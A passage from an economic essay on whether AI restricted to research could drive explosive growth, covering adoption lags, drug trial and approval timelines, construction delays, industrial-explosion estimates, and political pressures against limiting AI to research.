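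Releases kept rising as the tools improved, but they lagged further behind saved changes. The oldest tools, which only complete the line a programmer is typing, raised saved changes by 36% and releases by 10%, so the gain in releases was more than a quarter of the gain in saved changes. With the full set of tools, it was only a sixth, as we would expect if people were the bottleneck.

Customers were slower still. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any, and a growing share had almost no users. Either the additional apps are bad or people need time to discover the good ones. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, so their evidence, though unusually detailed, does not show whether adoption is delayed or capped.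 They also had no data on software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have had a larger effect.

### The case for slow diffusion, and the reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the general case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and learning to use those products. They expect the last step to take decades because people, firms and institutions change slowly. To illustrate the difference between trying AI and relying on it, they cite figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

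Narayanan and Kapoor write as though human institutions set a speed limit, as in the capped equation. But their main historical example, factory electrification, fits the gap-closing equation at least as well, because it took 40 years and then raised productivity quickly. If research-only AI followed a similar pattern, they would be right about the first few decades but could still be badly wrong about the eventual growth rate.

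The usual reply is that existing firms don't have to change, because new ones can replace them. This has happened in American retailing, where Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the labour productivity growth in the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing, rather than from existing shops improving.

A fast frontier would make this pressure very strong. If 5% of firms rebuilt each year, the frontier grew at 50%, and all firms were the same size, the firms that rebuilt within the past year would employ about 5% of workers and produce 42% of all output. The median firm would be about a thousand times less productive than the newest. It could not pay competitive wages, and its staff and customers would leave long before the gap became that wide. Adoption would then be faster than the equation assumes, unless the new firms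 could not find enough capable managers or the old ones obtained government protection.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes it easier to start a firm. Fruits and Stout describe a study of business registrations that found more first-time founders and smaller founding teams after the release of ChatGPT. This is because AI does managerial and technical work that founders used to need partners or employees to do. Research-only AI would, by definition, not do this work, so new firms would need as many people to run them as they do now.

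AI's own spread also probably overstates how quickly other inventions would be adopted. A company can give its staff a new AI model in an afternoon, over the internet, on computers it already owns. A new way of making steel or treating cancer needs equipment, trained people and often a regulator's approval before customers can decide whether to buy it.

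## How long do testing, approval and construction take?

Many inventions need years of testing, approval or construction before anyone can use them, and AI that automated only research would leave that work to people. A new drug has to be tested before a company can sell it, and a power station has to be planned and built before it can supply a factory. These steps would take time even if managers adopted every invention on the day it became available.

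### Delay and throughput

Suppose every new drug needs ten years of testing, but hospitals have room to test any number of drugs at once. If AI starts to produce 1,000 good drugs a year instead of 50, patients will start getting 1,000 new drugs a year ten years later. Testing delays the drugs but doesn't limit how many eventually reach patients.

Now suppose testing takes only one year, but hospitals have enough patients and staff to test just 100 drugs a year. The first extra drugs arrive quickly, but no more than 100 can arrive each year, however many AI designs. This is a limit on *throughput*, the number of inventions that can get through each year.

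A shortage of capacity can look like a delay, but a wait that keeps growing is a sign of a shortage. If developers submit 100 projects a year and officials can process only 80, the queue grows by 20 projects and the wait by three months each year.

American drug approvals show that more drugs can be approved each year without each one taking less time to develop. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an average of 25 new drugs a year between 2000 and 2010, about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024, and 46 in 2025. But the time that drugs spend in human development has not fallen. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports a typical time of 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, which equals the longest of the past decade. The data come from IQVIA, a company that runs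 trials.

### Where a drug's fifteen years go

Developing a drug starts with choosing a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and designing a molecule that acts on it. Researchers then test the molecule in cells and animals. Santoro (2026) puts this early work at four to six years.

Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II tests whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III tests whether the effect holds in a much larger group. Santoro puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase I trial, $13 million for Phase II, and $20 million for Phase III, though Phase III trials often cost far more.

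Much of the ten years is spent waiting. Drug Store News reported from IQVIA's previous annual review that the gaps between trials took up 17 months of a typical programme, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they had since grown by three months. The average time taken to enrol patients also rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months in a year. The FDA's own review is short by comparison, as the agency normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six if the drug has priority. Regulation takes so long mainly because companies have to gather the evidence it requires.

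In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* estimated that only 6.7% of drug candidates entering Phase I trials would be approved, based on trials from 2014 to 2023. Other sources give figures of up to 12%, probably in part because In Vivo counts a drug separately for each disease it is tested against. Failed candidates account for much of the cost of a successful drug, which *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts at $879 million to $2.6 billion.

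### If discovery took no time

A drug takes about 15 years to reach patients, with five years of early work and ten years of clinical development. If AI made the early work instant and changed nothing else, the total would fall by a third, to ten years.

Better drug candidates would shorten the wait for a treatment, even though the trials of a drug that works would take just as long. Suppose a company tests ten candidates for a disease at once, and starts on ten more only if they all fail. If each has a 6.7% chance of success, at least one will succeed 50% of the time, so the company needs two rounds on average. Two rounds take 30 years today, and would take 20 if discovery were instant. If AI also raised each candidate's chance of success to 18%, at least one would succeed 86% of the time, and the average wait would fall to about 12 years. These figures are rough, because a failed round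 usually ends early and candidates aimed at the same wrong target tend to fail together.

Better candidates would also reduce the number of trials needed, but the reduction depends on which stage's pass rate improves. The next table assumes that half of all candidates now pass Phase I, as Santoro reports, and that 29% of those pass Phase II, the industry average in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. For an overall success rate of 6.7%, about 46% of the candidates that pass Phase II must then pass Phase III and review.

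| Scenario | Candidates approved | Phase I tests per approved drug | Phase II tests | Phase III tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.7% | 14.9 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 85% pass Phase I | 11% | 8.8 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 85% pass Phase I and 45% pass Phase II | 18% | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| No candidate ever fails | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the Phase I success rate to 85% would make a candidate 70% more likely to reach the market, but the average number of Phase II and Phase III tests per approved drug would stay the same. At Santoro's average costs, trial spending per approved drug would fall by only 12%.

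The last row shows that if Phase III capacity is fixed, an AI that never chose a bad drug would raise the number of approvals by a factor of only 2.2. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, so that would mean about 170 a year. If companies could move money and staff freely from the early phases to Phase III, the factor would be 5.4, or 3.2 if a Phase III trial costs $100 million. Any larger increase would require more trials.

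Overall, there are enough people to take part in clinical trials. A thousand new drugs a year, each tested on 3,000 people, would need three million volunteers, less than 0.04% of the world's population. But there are shortages of patients with particular diseases, and of hospitals and trained staff to look after them. Capacity can sometimes grow quickly, though. China approved 879 trials of new drugs in 2020 and 1,483 in 2021, according to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China*.

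### How are AI-designed drugs doing?

AI-designed drugs have done well in Phase I trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives counts from a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which 21 of 24 passed. Even with such a small sample, the true pass rate is probably between 68% and 97%, well above the usual half. In Phase II, four of ten passed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which is consistent with either no improvement or a very large one.

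Newer counts differ on whether AI-enabled programmes do better in Phase II. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I, but that their Phase II results were about the same as those of similar companies. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) reports a 45% Phase II success rate for AI-focused companies, against 29% for the industry, but its data are also limited.

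The Phase I results may also make AI look better than it is. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes involve well-understood biology and use chemistry that seldom causes safety problems. Even a safe molecule fails in Phase II if it targets the wrong protein.

The most advanced AI-designed drug is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a Phase III trial, it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients within 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival drug. Its owner, Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in early 2027. This is a success, but Sotyktu acts on the same protein, so researchers already knew that the target worked. The designers also relied heavily on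 simulations of molecular physics, and it isn't obvious how much of the credit belongs to AI.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. The early work took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.

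Phase III began in September 2026. Planners want to enroll 320 patients at 47 hospitals and give each the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator, quoted by the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Human trials started in 2021, so the human stage would last eight or nine years, only slightly less than usual. AI saved about three years, nearly all of it before human trials began.

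AI drug discovery has also had disappointments. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs of a benefit did not last. Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. In *AI in Drug Discovery*, Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to early 2026 and concluded that AI had sped up early discovery without clearly improving late-stage success.

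AI might do more good by predicting which trials will fail. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that a start-up called BioinvestGPT shared forecasts for several prominent trials in advance, and five of six were right. It wrongly predicted that a Novartis heart drug would succeed. Six forecasts are far too few to rely on, but the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing, so even modestly accurate forecasts would be valuable.

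### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that December. Earlier vaccines had usually taken around a decade.

The companies still ran a Phase III trial with more than 40,000 people. To save time, they overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as it came in. Approval could still have been faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the FDA held its decisive meeting almost a month after the companies announced their results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice.

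A ten-year wait is therefore not inevitable. However, Covid-19 was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccine worked. A drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease needs much longer to show an effect, whatever the budget. The vaccines also got priority in every queue, which only a few products can have at once. In other drug programmes, the wait between trials peaked at 32 months in 2022, almost twice as long as it was later. The vaccine effort explains at most part of that peak, because the pandemic disrupted hospitals in many ways.

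### Permits and construction

In electricity, most of the wait may come before construction or during it, depending on the technology. The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build and run two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first of the two began commercial operation in July 2023. Permission took four years, and building and commissioning took more than eleven. (American builders had little recent practice with reactors, so this is a bad case and not a typical one.)

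Builders can often finish a solar farm in a year or two, but its owners must first get permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from the connection request to operation, compared with less than two years in 2008. By the end of 2023, the projects waiting to connect had about twice the capacity of all the country's existing power plants. Many of those projects were speculative, but the longer wait suggests that the connection process can't keep up with requests. Faster approvals would help only if somebody also built the new power lines these projects need.

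Construction times that cause little trouble at today's growth rates would cause much more in a fast-growing economy. At 2% annual growth, an economy is 35% larger when a 15-year project opens than when it began. At 30%, it is 51 times as large. Even a five-year project would open in an economy 3.7 times as large, so companies would have to start building several times more capacity than they currently needed, expecting demand to grow to match. They might well do so, but they would also need several times as many builders and transformers, and several times as much steel.

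Artificial researchers run on computers that need chips and electricity. Delays in building chip factories and power stations therefore slow the feedback loop itself, whereas a delay to a cancer drug mostly postpones that drug's own benefits.

### How much of the delay is a choice?

One argument for careful approval is that, on the figures above, about 87 of every 100 drugs that pass Phase I never reach the market, mostly because they do not work or have serious side effects. If companies could sell drugs after Phase I, patients would mostly be buying these failed drugs. The FDA recently rejected the lung cancer drug ivonescimab because its Phase III trial had not shown that patients lived longer.

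Automated research would make regulators' job harder because they would face many more products, and less familiar ones. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century's technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A tenfold acceleration would have roughly that effect on people who could not speed up.

If AI became good enough at choosing drugs, much of this case would weaken, because testing every drug on thousands of people makes less sense when 90% of the drugs would pass. But regulators could confirm that pass rate only by continuing to run full trials, at least on a random sample of drugs. The first AI-designed drugs would therefore have to go through something like the present system, which again suggests a delay of years followed by faster approvals.

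The FDA has already loosened its requirements considerably. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* found that the average number of studies behind an approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. The FDA has since made a single convincing trial its default requirement. Under a separate priority scheme, it approved two cancer applications in 44 and 55 days, according to BioWorld's *Viridian sinks on top-line phase III elegrobart data in TED*. Both applications, however, were for additions to existing approvals.

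Yet clinical development of a drug still took ten years in 2025, so requiring fewer studies did not speed it up. BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* (2026) argues that the new default will probably save less than the FDA hopes, because foreign regulators and insurers may keep asking for more evidence. Outside medicine, too, regulation is at most a partial explanation. EIG cites research by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok that found federal regulation alone could not explain why American business has become less dynamic.

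Bigger benefits from new medicines would increase the pressure to loosen approval rules. If halving the death rate is worth roughly half of GDP a year, each year's delay to the medicines that could do it costs that much, and voters might not tolerate the delay for long. But officials have good reason to be cautious even when caution causes more deaths than it prevents, because the victims of a bad drug appear on the news and people who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify.

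Politicians can change the rules in a year and pay for more reviewers and trial sites within a few years, but they cannot shorten the time a slow disease takes to respond to treatment. For medicines, a delay of several years therefore seems much more likely than a permanent limit on how many can be tested and approved each year, provided that governments and companies expand the trial system as candidate drugs arrive.

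### Inventions that skip the queue

Some inventions need almost no approval or construction. A company can send millions of computers a better compression algorithm or a faster method for scheduling deliveries overnight, though users may ignore it, as they have ignored many of the new apps that AI helped to write.

Whether software needs approval depends on what it does. Programs that fly aircraft or diagnose patients need it, and the FDA had authorised more than 950 AI-enabled medical devices by 2025. People would use a pure research AI's discoveries in software, mathematics and logistics years before its drugs and reactors. The early gains would come mostly from the parts of the economy that run on existing equipment.

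## Could research invent its way past the human bottlenecks?

Builders, nurses and laboratory technicians hold growth back partly because nobody has invented a good substitute for them. If AI did all the research, it could work on that problem, and might design laboratory robots, factories that run without staff, quicker tests for new medicines, and products simple enough for anybody to install. The growth ceilings calculated so far depend on a fixed list of tasks that people still do, and AI that was good enough at inventing could shorten that list.

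This reply succeeds only if the bottleneck is a technical problem, research goes towards solving it, somebody builds the new machines quickly, and people allow and buy them.

### Aiming research at whatever is slow

Laboratory work is the easiest case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that simulations could replace many physical experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics. Where experiments remained scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the best ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent research input as

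$$R = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

where $C$ is thinking and $P$ is physical work and equipment. If $P$ never grows, $C$ has to grow about 43% faster than it otherwise would to keep progress going at the same pace. They consider that affordable, because AI research effort grows fivefold a year even in their conservative scenario.

But this equation has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of technicians. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the typical estimate for research teams, unlimited thinking would multiply research by only $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. Getting past that limit requires increasing $P$ by putting robots in the laboratory.

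Other bottlenecks are only partly technical. A blood test that reliably predicted the course of Alzheimer's disease would let drug trials finish years earlier, but researchers would have to follow patients for years to find out whether it was reliable. Some parents also would not want a robot babysitter at any price.

Prices steer inventors towards bottlenecks. As Baumol's cost disease raises spending on nursing, the market grows for machines that do part of a nurse's job. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that automation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings back some of the demand for labour.

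A rough calculation with Aghion and colleagues' growth formula suggests that for output per person to grow by 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 15% of the remaining human tasks every year. That assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. If it is 0.3, the figure rises to 21%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in the United States since 1950 has been 1.7% a year. Inventors would therefore have to automate tasks roughly nine to twelve times as fast as in the past, and keep doing so as the remaining tasks became harder to automate. A vastly larger research effort might manage this, but prices alone do not guarantee it.

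### Machines that build machines

The boldest version of the reply is an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so that production no longer depends on the number of workers. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision.

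MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the speed in two ways. Suppose a set of automated factories takes two years to build another set of the same size. If the owners use three-quarters of their factories to build more factories and the rest to make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

Robots might multiply faster. A robot that works almost around the clock puts in about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so replacing a worker on $50,000 a year could be worth $250,000 a year to its owner. At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in under six months, even after $25,000 a year for electricity and wear. If the owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the stock could double in that time. (This works only while wages stay near today's level. Robots that multiplied this quickly would soon push down the price of the work they do.)

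Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, also controls robots. He then uses official American tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, growth would depend only on how quickly its equipment could produce copies of itself.

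*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the technical version of his argument, puts the maximum growth rate at 56% a year, compounded continuously, if factories keep their present hours. The economy would then double in about 15 months. At emergency rates of use, the maximum is 79%, and the economy would double in under 11 months. Binder notes that earlier studies of full automation, including one by Davidson and Rose Hadshar in 2025, reached similar results. If people consumed half of what the economy produced, doubling would take about 20 months.

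These figures assume the production methods of 2017, with machines in place of workers and no new technology. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* argues that redesigned production could grow even faster, partly because factories without people need no equipment to accommodate them and owners could put up cheap, short-lived buildings.

However, the estimates are for physical output, such as steel and electricity, not GDP. Binder says this explicitly, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. As in the earlier example with one fast and one slow sector, physical output could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly, because spending would shift to whatever machines still could not do. The extra output would still be useful to a government that wanted tanks, but doubling steel output every year does not show that GDP would grow by 30%.

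### Energy, ore and the first few years

Today's economy is badly suited to copying itself, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and services and relatively few machine tools. Suppose that investors put a fraction $s$ of GDP each year into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows on its own at a rate $g$. If a dollar of yearly output requires $v$ dollars of capital, total output doubles after

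$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g\,v}{s}\right)$$

*The AI industrial explosion part 2* finds that this takes about five years if $s$ is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and about twelve years if $s$ is 0.1%. A tiny group of enthusiasts could therefore start an industrial explosion while everyone else carried on as before, though it would take about seven years longer.

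Binder also simulated the transition for 71 industries. Machinery output doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities take much longer because power stations need so much capital. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. That is an average growth rate of about 17% a year for the first doubling and 35% for the second. Energy would therefore probably keep the economy below the usual threshold for transformative growth for several years, even if AI could do all human work.

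Raw materials are a smaller problem than they seem. Poorer ores would raise the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc two- or threefold over the first several doublings, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times the size of America's present one with today's methods would largely exhaust the reserves. At present costs, an economy that switched to electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants would double closer to every two years than every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that collecting the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would let people use 100 times as much energy as they do now.

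Computer chips are harder to judge. Binder's central estimate is that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building, replaces more than a hundred workers. This depends on a guess about how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible guesses go up to about a hundred times higher. At that level, the same server would replace roughly one worker. Some readers of Binder's series also doubt that manufacturers could double production of the most advanced chips every year. He thinks they could, but acknowledges he has not studied chips in detail.

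In the early stages, people would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gear unit that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing reducer production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

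A shortage of labour is a weak objection at this stage, because factories making ten million robots a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and at most 120,000 staff. Time is a stronger objection. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Even with wartime urgency and enormous government spending, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Ten million robots working around the clock would also work only as many hours as about 50 million people, a little over 1% of the world's workforce.

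Demand could also run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for output to double about three times. Further growth would require people to want new things or governments to have reasons to keep building weapons.

### Who runs the machines?

The industrial explosion depends on AI that can both design and run factories. Binder argues that robots have lacked intelligence rather than capable bodies. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones. But the industrial arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. A research-only AI could design a better arm. If AI then controls that arm on a production line, the resulting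 growth comes from automating production as well as research. Forethought's opening phase also goes beyond research, because an AI that directs factory workers is managing a firm.

A research-only AI could still invent machines that work without AI. Washing machines saved people hours of labour with little more than a motor and a timer. It could also write fixed programs for conventional robots, which would make the robots much cheaper to set up. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that factory robots once designed for a single activity can now switch tasks with a tweak to their code. It seems reasonable to count writing such a program as research, since the program is a design like any other. Fixed programs work much better on a production line, where every part arrives in the same place, than in a hospital ward or on a building site.

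How far output could grow then depends on how much human work needs intelligence on the spot. Binder considers an economy in which people still do one task in 20. Output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. He expects engineers to have automated those tasks too by then. But if the tasks needed AI on the spot and AI were restricted to research, people would have to keep doing them, and 20-fold would be the limit unless other work could substitute for those tasks. That is still a high limit, since reaching it in 20 years would mean growth of 16% a year. If ordinary machines could take over only half of what people now do, output could double, which over the same period is 3.5% a year.

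### Would AI replace researchers first?

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI would not automate research before the rest of the economy. To replace researchers entirely, AI would have to operate computers, coordinate with colleagues, manage long projects and handle equipment. An AI with all these abilities could already do most other jobs. They therefore expect several waves of job losses before AI takes over research, and think public opinion about AI will have changed profoundly by then.

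This argument is convincing for a drug laboratory but less so for AI research. Leading AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even while AI is expensive to run. Research also depends on rare successes, while surgery has to go right nearly every time. An AI with 99 bad ideas and one excellent one can therefore be valuable in research if somebody can tell them apart. Few laws restrict who may write an AI company's code.

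Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI companies can observe their own work and generate the data needed to automate it. It predicts that software research would be automated first. Chip design would come later than software because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

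Evidence from 2026 fits this order fairly well so far. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But he compares Claude running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Robots are further behind. According to Denain and Rivière, most buyers of humanoid robots want them for research or marketing, because few of the robots can do much useful work.

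But this does not refute Erdil and Barnett. Programmers work in every industry, and a model that writes code for an AI company can write it for a bank, so the spread of AI coding also fits the broad automation they predicted. Their claim was about replacing researchers entirely, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested this year still lacked the judgement to do open-ended research on their own.

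A company whose AI could do all AI research could presumably use it to build a model for office work soon afterwards. Whichever job is automated first, automation is unlikely to stay limited to research unless somebody enforces that limit.

### Research-only AI against broad automation

How much growth would such a restriction cost? Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that growth becomes explosive in the formal sense once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, including production. This follows from the condition for explosive growth given earlier. If AI does the same share $f$ of every kind of work, the condition is

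$$1f + 5f + 0.53f + f = 7.53f > 1$$

so $f$ has to exceed 13%. The same condition gives the threshold when AI may do only some kinds of work:

| Work that AI may do | Share of those tasks it must do for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All research and production | 13% |
| All research, no production | 15% |
| Production and general research, but no software or chip research | 65% |
| General research only | Not explosive even at 100% |

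On these numbers, allowing AI to work in production makes a huge difference if it is barred from working on software and chips, but almost none otherwise.

The table leaves out bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge about their 13% figure. Including bottlenecks reverses the comparison. Suppose people keep half of all production tasks and can move freely between them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output can then rise at most fourfold, however much research improves the machines that do the other half. Broad automation that took over 95% of tasks would raise the limit to 400-fold.

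Broad automation does not need automated research to transform growth, either. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many growth models and conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, because machines could make more machines. Binder's calculation leads to the same conclusion for real industries.

Forecasts of AI's overall effect usually combine several channels, which makes them hard to apply to research alone. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for example, models how growth in computing power affects the automation of tasks, and links both to research and investment. It includes adjustment costs, which slow sudden changes in investment. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions with the economist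 Daron Acemoglu's estimate of an extra 0.1 percentage points over the next few years. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Binder complains that a widely cited forecast by a Nobel laureate, apparently Acemoglu's, in effect assumes that AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level for a decade.

### The pressure to lift a restriction

Companies would have strong reasons to use AI outside research, because employers spend far more on ordinary labour than on research, and a company that automates ordinary labour can charge for the work directly. It could also offer investors a quicker return than most laboratories could promise. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

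Governments would feel the pressure too. If one American state banned the robots, Binder argues, factories would go to the state next door. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including of weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a single country that waived its permit requirements and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. Forethought's conversation also raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race.

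Countries sometimes refuse useful technologies that their neighbours keep. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France went on running dozens. But that decision cost Germany only a small fraction of its income. Refusing technology that doubles the economy every year or two would cost far more, and voters could see how much richer neighbouring countries were becoming.

A restriction would also be hard to police, because the same model might both design a factory and run it. Each year, a research AI of the kind Hubinger proposes could produce designs for better robots and cheaper power stations, so the later a government broke the agreement, the easier it would be to start automating production.

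Control over chips might help for a while. According to Forethought, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are important to the supply of advanced chips, so an agreement among a few governments could limit how many artificial workers anyone else could run. New chip factories take years to build, and other countries would have to master the technology first. But the agreement would have to cover how people use chips they already own, and every company with a research AI would have many of them.
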